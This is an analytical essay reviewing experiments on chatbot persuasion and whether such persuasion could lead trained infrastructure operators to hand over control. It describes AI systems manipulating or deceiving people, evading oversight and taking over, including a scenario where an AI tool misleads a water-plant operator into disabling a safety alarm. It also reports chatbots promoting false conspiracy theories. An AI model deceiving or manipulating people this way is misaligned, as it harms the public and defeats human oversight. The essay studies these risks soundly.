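# AI persuasion: changing people's beliefs compared with getting trained operators to do harm

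## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people think or do. Researchers study it mostly through experiments in which members of the public discuss a political or factual question with a chatbot and give their opinion before and after. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its university partners tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. Other researchers have used chatbots to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans could prepare in advance and stood to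 win £1,000.

Some people reason that if an AI can change minds in an experiment, it could also talk the operators of power grids, water plants or weapons into handing over control. Operators are people who have the training and authority to run a technical system, work under procedures, and answer for their mistakes. The systems in question are critical infrastructure, meaning their failure would endanger many people. Handing over control means either giving an AI, or someone acting for it, the access or authority to run such a system, or carrying out the AI's harmful instructions.

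In the experiments, the persuader (the party trying to change someone's mind or conduct) faces a lay audience, meaning members of the public with no training in the matter and no duty that depends on it. The conclusion extends the results to operators, who have both the training and such a duty.

### Who holds the worry and who doubts it

The best-known statement of the worry is an October 2023 post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, does not mention operators or infrastructure. Two years later, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the episode notes for Conversations with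 Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with very fast AI progress, makes a claim closer to the one about operators. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI persuasion is already within the human range and could soon go well beyond the best human persuaders. The essay also argues that superhuman manipulation is a key capability in many of the earliest and likeliest routes to an AI takeover. "Superhuman" here means only substantially better than the best human politicians or diplomats, and doesn't require hypnotic power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the narrower point that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight in scenarios where humans lose control of them.

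Linch does not think present systems are superhuman persuaders. An earlier essay, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), placed AI between the median person and the median professional if persuasion includes deception, relationship-building and everything else that happens outside a single text conversation. The worry is therefore about how persuasive AI will become, and the experiments are early evidence.

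Doubters point to the conditions of those experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the results but thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it, and that changing a settled view is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default, and that neither is true in an election campaign or on social media. Both arguments are mainly about mass persuasion and apply only partly to operators. An operator's job includes reading messages and answering calls, so an AI may get an operator's attention more easily than a voter's, but gaining an operator's trust is probably harder.

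Other sceptics question how much anyone can achieve with words. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* compares a brilliant AI that can only communicate by text to a brilliant chess program with half its pieces, which would lose to a mediocre player. An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, gives an evolutionary reason for doubt: people who were easily talked into important actions by strangers they didn't trust would have fared badly. It accepts, though, that long contact with an AI could have large effects, because friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisers do. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) questions takeover itself, and finds it unlikely that rogue AI would overthrow governments by military force.

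### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Part of the disagreement is about what "AI persuasion" means. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) wrote in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that existing definitions were unclear, and researchers have not agreed on one since.

Simon defines persuasion narrowly as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Linch uses the word for a range of abilities that includes lying, emotional pressure and the selective use of true facts, and excludes only crude force, such as a robot pointing a gun, and crude payment. The appendix to Forethought's October essay also excludes a fully neutral presentation of the facts. Both writers would therefore count an honest but one-sided argument as persuasion, but only Linch would count a lie, and perhaps only Simon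 would count a neutral briefing.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines influence as any change that one party brings about in another's beliefs or behaviour. It defines persuasion as influence that works through the target's own thinking and that the target could in principle resist. Persuasion is either rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, or manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how the target decides. Deception is manipulation by means of false beliefs. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation, since a persuader can mislead with a careful choice of true facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes much the same distinctions.

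Not everyone accepts this nesting. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about AI agents acting on one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as separate processes, and notes that deception takes skills that persuasion does not, such as working out what the target cannot check. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from deception by whether the persuader acts as though the claim is true. By that test, an AI that makes a false claim but acts consistently with it has not deceived anyone, however much harm the error does.

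For the question about operators, it is more useful to define persuasion broadly, as changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. Deception is causing a false belief, for example about who is asking or what an action will do. Social engineering is deceiving people in an organisation so that they give access or break a rule. A narrow definition of persuasion, limited to honest communication, would exclude social engineering, which is an obvious tactic for a hostile persuader. With the broad definition, readers may mistake evidence that chatbots argue well for evidence that they deceive well.

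Attitudes also differ from behaviour. An attitude is what a person says they think of a claim or policy, usually on a scale, while behaviour is what they do, such as signing, paying or pressing a button. Handing over control is therefore behaviour, whatever the operator's attitude. Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, but the final study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour and found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

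### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers ask 2,000 adults whether they support a new railway line, then randomly assign them to two groups of 1,000. Support starts at 40% in both groups. Each person in one group spends ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the railway. The other group is the comparison group, which does not receive the persuasion and chats about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the original question again. Support has risen to 50% in the first group and 41% in the comparison group.

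The chatbot's effect is the extra rise:

(50 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 9 percentage points

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 50% is ten points. One of those ten points would probably have come anyway, because people change their answers when asked twice or after seeing a news story in between. Random assignment justifies subtracting that point. If participants had chosen their own group, railway enthusiasts might have picked the railway conversation. With random assignment, the groups should be alike apart from chance differences, even in ways nobody measured.

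Chance can still affect the results, so the large samples are valuable. With 1,000 people in each group, the data would be consistent with a true effect of about 5 to 13 points. With 100 in each, the range would be roughly −5 to 23 points, and the researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect. Many teams, including Hackenburg and colleagues, also preregister their experiments by filing their plan before collecting data, so they cannot quietly pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

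In other studies, people give their position as a number from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. If the average rises from 45 to 55, the average attitude has shifted by ten points, which does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. To compare studies with different scales, researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25, a ten-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations.

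With the chatbot, 50 people in every 100 support the railway, but 41 would have supported it anyway, so the nine-point rise does not mean that the chatbot can persuade half the population. The rise is also an average, so it does not give the odds of persuading any one person. The people who changed their minds may already have been close to undecided, and the average reveals little about someone who is firmly opposed or who would lose a job by agreeing.

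### How a survey participant differs from an operator

In these experiments, researchers pay participants to talk with a chatbot. The participants differ from operators in at least seven ways.

- A participant has to give an opinion or perhaps a small donation, while an operator would have to grant access to a dangerous system or change how it runs.
- Changing an answer costs the participant next to nothing, whereas compliance could cost the operator a career or a criminal record, and could cost other people their lives.
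- Participants often know little about the issue, but operators have learned how their system behaves and which requests are abnormal.
- Nobody depends on a participant's answer, while an operator has a duty to the public that can include refusing orders, as Forethought notes of officers in nuclear forces who receive a manifestly unlawful one.
- A participant normally answers as soon as the conversation ends, and an operator can often stop to check, though in an emergency there may be only seconds.
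- The participant decides alone, whereas operators have colleagues and sometimes a two-person rule, a requirement that two authorised people agree before an action can go ahead.
- Few participants expect the chatbot to be an adversary, but security training teaches operators that some of the people who contact them are hostile.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought of an AI's position as fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

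People may therefore resist an AI they recognise as an AI less than they would resist a human, at least when nothing is at stake. How far this applies to operators is doubtful, because an operator can resist a persuader without answering its arguments, by refusing, calling back on a known number or asking a supervisor.

Some of the differences make it easier to get an operator to do harm. Emergencies leave less time for checking, and people who work under procedures are used to acting on instructions. Much depends on whether the operator realises there is a decision to make.

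### Three ways an operator might do harm

An operator at a water plant could come to commit the same harmful act, switching off a safety alarm, in three quite different ways.

An operator might be deceived about who wants an alarm turned off or what a switch does. She then believes she is doing her job properly, so her sense of duty offers little protection. Protection has to come from training that makes her suspicious and from checks on who is asking and what the action will do.

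She might instead trust wrong advice. The plant's own AI tool reports that the alarm is faulty, and she accepts the report without looking at the instruments, knowing that it came from the tool. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the greater danger comes from an adviser people benefit from trusting and whose errors they may not notice, rather than from the salesman's pitch they mistakenly picture. The tool need not be pursuing any goal, since an innocent error can do as much damage as a planned one. If the tool misleads her on purpose, the case also counts as deception, so the two categories overlap. They still need different remedies, because confirming who is speaking exposes an impostor but doesn't help when a genuine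 adviser is wrong.

Or she might know that the alarm protects people and switch it off anyway. She would then be an insider, someone who uses legitimate access against the organisation. A persuader would have to give her a reason that outweighed her duty, the danger to others and the risk to herself, and any colleague who had to approve would need to go along too. The reason might be a cause, a payment or a threat. Threats are a borderline case of persuasion. Forethought counts blackmail, which takes skill, but not holding a gun to someone's head, which takes almost none.

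The political experiments resemble this knowing kind of harm more than the other two, because the participant can see what the chatbot wants her to accept and decides whether to accept it. Deception and bad advice can work without changing the operator's convictions. An AI could get an operator to switch off the alarm without converting anyone to its cause, and a chatbot's record in debates is poor evidence of how often that would happen. Better evidence comes from studies of fraud against an organisation's staff and of professionals working with automated tools.

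## Experiments on political and conspiracy beliefs

Psychologists have long treated conspiracy believers as the standard example of people who resist evidence. The usual explanation is that such beliefs satisfy a need to feel certain, in control or special, so believers ignore facts that threaten them. If a chatbot can change these people's minds, it is easier to imagine one changing a reluctant operator's mind.

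### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model condensed each description into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model received each person's reasons and rating and was told to argue against the theory. The comparison group discussed a neutral topic with it. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they rated the statement again at the end.

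The analysis covered 2,190 believers in two experiments. In the first, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. This was a fall of about 20% from the treated participants' initial level of belief. Most of them still leaned towards believing the theory afterwards, but in the first experiment 27% had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The researchers found no significant recovery in belief after ten days or after two months. Average belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories also fell by about three points, although each conversation had covered only one theory.

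The effect was only about six points among people who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world. People with greater trust in AI and institutions changed their beliefs more.

*Science* later published an editorial expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the screening criteria were applied differently in the paper and the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The journal began evaluating a corrected analysis from Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. An expression of concern warns readers during such an evaluation and is not a retraction. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political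 scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact figures are therefore provisional, but the main result looks sound.

Other experiments found similar effects. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Dialogues tailored to each person's claim reduced confidence in it more than a neutral conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong did. Appealing to people's values worked no better than giving them information. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, fact-based dialogues durably weakened antisemitic conspiracy beliefs. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways in an experiment with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Purpose-built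 chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reported that researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon had used chatbots to counter conspiracy theories that were still emerging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-wrote the election-fraud study, so Nyhan's experiments are the more independent confirmation.

### Talking people into them

In all of these experiments the chatbot argued for the better-supported side, so it might have succeeded because it had the stronger case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

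| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against one, and removing its safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to be accurate cut its effect when arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds, but barely changed its effect when arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did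 argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

The accuracy instruction did not make the model harmless, because a persuader can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. An instruction also protects people only if whoever runs the chatbot chooses to include it. A developer's built-in safeguards are harder for a user to leave out, and they can work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others, and belief among its participants fell by 14 points.

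These participants began near the middle of the scale, at about 55 out of 100, so the experiment shows how far an AI can push someone who is undecided, not that it can win over a confident sceptic. Very large changes toward the truth were also more common than very large changes away from it. With the safeguard-free model, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. In the same experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level.

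The researchers also asked participants in the last experiment to write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by less than nine points with either Claude or Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant, although private belief had moved by similar amounts in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about a possibly false claim when their reputation is at stake. If so, even a mild risk to their reputation can keep people from acting on a belief they have been persuaded to hold.

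### Moving political opinions

Political questions differ from conspiracy theories because both sides usually have respectable arguments. The largest experiments are the AISI tests of 19 models, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. British adults each discussed one issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

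The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise it to an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. The effect faded faster than in the 2024 conspiracy study.

The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points; they were thought to be the same size, but OpenAI had refined them differently after the main training. A small open model's effect rose from about six points to nine when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, which made it about as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o. A persuader may therefore not need the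 largest models, and controls on those models alone would miss smaller persuasive ones.

Personal information made surprisingly little difference. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on data that included their age, gender and politics, never added more than one point. This is evidence against the popular idea that AI persuades by exploiting each person's psychological weaknesses, but the experiments did not test the effect of the intimate knowledge an assistant might gather over months.

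Elections are a harder test because many voters have already made up their minds. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

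Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*, said this was about four times the effect of a typical advert and reported larger effects in Canada and Poland. The points measure how people said they felt about the candidates, not how they voted.

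The same team ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. The result probably differed from the one for Trump because most Americans had spent years forming a view of him and very little time thinking about psychedelics. An operator's belief that an alarm matters rests on training and experience, so it is probably more like an opinion of Trump.

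In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign adverts. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two issues: a $15 minimum wage, and lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally. On immigration, a chatbot conversation raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a video advert by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the advert blank, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study and estimated an advert's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for a chatbot.

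The adverts lasted less than a minute, whereas a typical conversation ran to seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The result therefore compares the two methods as a campaign might use them, but it doesn't show that the AI would persuade better than a person given equal time.

In the second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The order was the same on both issues, so persuasiveness seems to be a fairly general property of a model.

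### Against expert human persuaders

A fairer comparison gives a human persuader the same time, audience and medium as the AI. The study with the £1,000 prizes used this design, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since extended it with a follow-up survey in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a person or an AI, without being told which. The typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to a non-political conversation.

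| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

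The debaters, who included four world champions, had also chosen the issues. Even so, no individual in any group was reliably better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

To close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of training. The debaters practised against the AI, studied how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

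Shortening the AI's messages and slowing them down worked much better. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of roughly that length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, and the data were consistent with an advantage of less than two points for either side.

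The AI's advantage over experts may therefore come more from the written chat format than from any deeper skill. The chat system stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, and both rules may have slowed them further. Nobody can take in 294 spoken words in a second, so a telephone call would remove at least some of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, and an AI might have other strengths there. On the question of whether an AI could get trained operators to do harm, an AI that only tied with champion debaters would still be a capable persuader, but its ability would be within the human range.

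Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered the follow-up had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Fading matters less for an operator than for a voter, because an operator might have to stay persuaded for only a few minutes to carry out a harmful action.

### How the chatbots persuade

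The leading explanation is that chatbots quickly supply many factual claims relevant to what a person has just said. If someone opposes the railway line from the earlier example because of its cost, the chatbot can draw on what it has learned about construction budgets, ticket revenue and the price of building roads instead, and reply at once with half a dozen claims about cost. The person may accept some of them and raise a different worry, such as noise, and the chatbot replies with claims about that. After six exchanges the person has read more than 30 claims, each addressing an objection they hold, and has had little chance to check any of them. A human opponent might know just as much but couldn't recall it and write it down so fast.

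Several findings support this account. In the 2025 British experiments, instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling, moral appeals and other techniques from research on persuasion did less, and some did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. In the contest with the debaters, limiting how fast and how much the AI could write cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants then rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less, while their sense of being understood fell by only about half as much.

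The evidence that chatbots persuade people by responding to what they say is less direct. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A conversation lets the chatbot deal with objections, but it also contains more words and takes longer, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

The speed limit has a similar problem because it changed the length of messages, the delay and the number of claims all at once. The result shows that at least one of these gives AI its lead, but it doesn't prove that the claims are responsible. Even if they are, Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether every claim adds a little, whether a long list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

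Chen and colleagues found a more direct exception when they gave their models the same instruction to concentrate on information and saw no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across the conversations, persuasion was strongly associated with suggesting concrete actions but not clearly associated with citing sources and numbers. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who already seem to agree. Still, information looks like the main source of persuasion for many models, but not all.

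### The cost in accuracy

An AI that relies on making many claims to persuade people may make more inaccurate ones. In the 2025 British experiments, automated checks rated 81% of nearly 467,000 claims as accurate, but nearly 30% were inaccurate in the configurations that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive. When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

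The false claims were probably a by-product, not the reason for the success. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the experiments as a whole, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than those with the same number of claims and fewer false ones.

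In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Participants also felt they had learned something about as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warned that models in the election experiments spread uneven inaccuracies even when told to be truthful.

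Accuracy mattered little on policy questions, but the accuracy instruction greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories. This may be because plenty of true facts support each side of a debate over taxes or railways, whereas few good ones support a false conspiracy theory. A persuader trying to justify a dangerous action at a power plant would often be short of true facts too, and might have to invent them. Operators could catch inventions about their own equipment that a lay audience would miss. None of these experiments tested experts in their own field, although the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0.

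### What the scores leave out

People may also accept weak claims because they don't argue back. In the studies by Tomaino described earlier, participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Participants in the contest with human experts weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI, so believing it is an AI may not be the only reason people argue less. Long, rapid messages may also leave them less chance to think of an objection, whoever sends them.

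The AI retained 14% of its effect at the follow-up, while the human persuaders retained 5%. Opinions formed without much thought tend not to last, so this suggests that the lack of argument was not the whole explanation. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes another study in which beliefs changed by the same amount whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. This conflicts with Tomaino's finding, perhaps because arguments about conspiracy theories depend on evidence, while Tomaino's participants were discussing matters of opinion.

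An attitude score taken a few minutes after a conversation doesn't measure how people saw the chatbot. The same ten-point shift could come from someone who treated it as a reference book, someone who enjoyed the debate and lost, or someone who saw no point in arguing with a machine. These people might respond very differently the next time the chatbot contacted them. The first would probably keep believing the chatbot until they caught it in an error, and the second might come back with better arguments.

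In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, participants rated the chatbot that argued for their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the supportive chatbot, even though it had often misled them. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used it often were harder to persuade. Familiarity and trust therefore seem to have opposite effects, and an operator who works with an AI tool every day might have a lot of both.

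### Nothing to lose by agreeing

The experiments differ in subject, country and model, but in every one the target loses little or nothing by agreeing. Someone who moved from 40 to 60 on a question about taxes did not pay more tax, and the researchers never published the mock social media posts. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured real charitable donations, but participants could give at most a £1 bonus.

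Participants in these experiments hear many plausible claims, have no quick way to check them, and would gain little by trying, so it can be quite reasonable for them to defer to a well-informed stranger. The size of an attitude shift does not show how much of it would last if being wrong had serious consequences.

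## From a changed opinion in a study to an action outside it

For persuasion to lead to harmful action outside a study, the persuader has to get people's attention without a researcher paying them to listen, and those people then have to act on their new opinion.

### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested the step from opinion to action in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants first rated their support for a real petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. The petitions' subjects ranged from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of mother pigs. Participants then talked with an AI by text for about seven minutes on average. The researchers had told the AI to get a signature without revealing this aim. In the comparison group, the AI instead discussed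 a neutral topic such as recycling.

Everyone then had the chance to sign, which meant opening a separate page, typing their full name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation and pressing the button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, not those who said they would sign and then gave up.

| Action | Experiment | Effect of the AI conversation |
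|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | First | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signing the petition | Second | +19.7 percentage points |
| Leaving money with the organisation when offered a switch to another charity | First | +11.3 percentage points |
| Choosing the organisation to receive 25p | Second | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donating from a study bonus | First | +4.9% of the bonus (about 8p) |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | First | +2.3 clicks |

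Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that the effects they had measured on signing were comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

Clicking was the most tedious action, and the effect on it was weak. The effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. The actions are measured in different units, so the table doesn't rank them, but an AI that can get people to sign something can't always get them to put in much effort.

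### Why opinions and signatures moved separately

The conversations also increased people's support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the versions of the AI that increased support the most did not collect the most signatures.

The first experiment had 15 versions, made by combining five models with three types of conversation. The researchers estimated each version's effect on support and its effect on signing, then calculated the correlation (r) between the two effects across the versions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two effects rise together in a perfectly straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Here r was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

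Fifteen versions and eight strategies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 across the versions, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 across the strategies. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The experiments therefore don't rule out a moderate link between changing opinions and changing behaviour, but they make it unsafe to assume that the AI with the largest effect on a survey scale will also be the best at getting people to act.

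The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show whether the participants who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

There is better evidence that what changes people's opinions differs from what gets them to sign. Factual information, which seems to be the main way chatbots change opinions, was no better than other approaches at getting people to sign. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with about 13 for the mixture. In the second experiment, the same strategy was among the best of the eight for raising support and the worst for getting signatures.

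The versions that participants said taught them the most also had the largest effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations with signing were slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

Every strategy, including giving information, raised signing by at least 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose among all the other strategies worked best, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan how they would act, at 21.2. Because the choice of strategy made so little difference, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

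### People who already agreed

The researchers then separated out people who had supported the petition from the start, rating their agreement above 5 out of 7. The effect on signing came mainly from these supporters, while the effect on opinions came mainly from everyone else. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, though the researchers checked that the pattern wasn't simply due to supporters having no room to move up the scale.

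Suppose the petition opposes facial recognition. One participant moves from 2 to 4 out of 7 in agreement after talking to the AI, then closes the page without signing. Another stays at 6 and signs because nobody had asked her before. The study records a change in opinion and a signature, but they come from different people. Political scientists call the second case mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act.

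An operator who opposes switching off an alarm is in the first participant's position. A persuader would have to change her mind and then get her to act, and the evidence that AI can get people to act comes mainly from people who did not need to be persuaded first. Even the results for the other group may overstate the persuader's chances, because that group included everyone who rated their agreement at 5 or below, from firm opponents to neutral people and mild supporters, and because no participant had a duty to refuse.

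This protects an operator only if she knows what she is being asked to do. If someone has tricked her into thinking the alarm is due for routine maintenance, she already agrees with what she believes she is doing and may only need to be asked. An employee with a grievance against the company might also start out sympathetic to harming it. The petition experiments are much less reassuring about these two cases than about a loyal operator who understands the act.

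### Donations to charity

The contest between AI and human experts described earlier ended with a study of donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

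Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or the AI, or a non-political one in the comparison group, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, just over three times as much. The first version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more.

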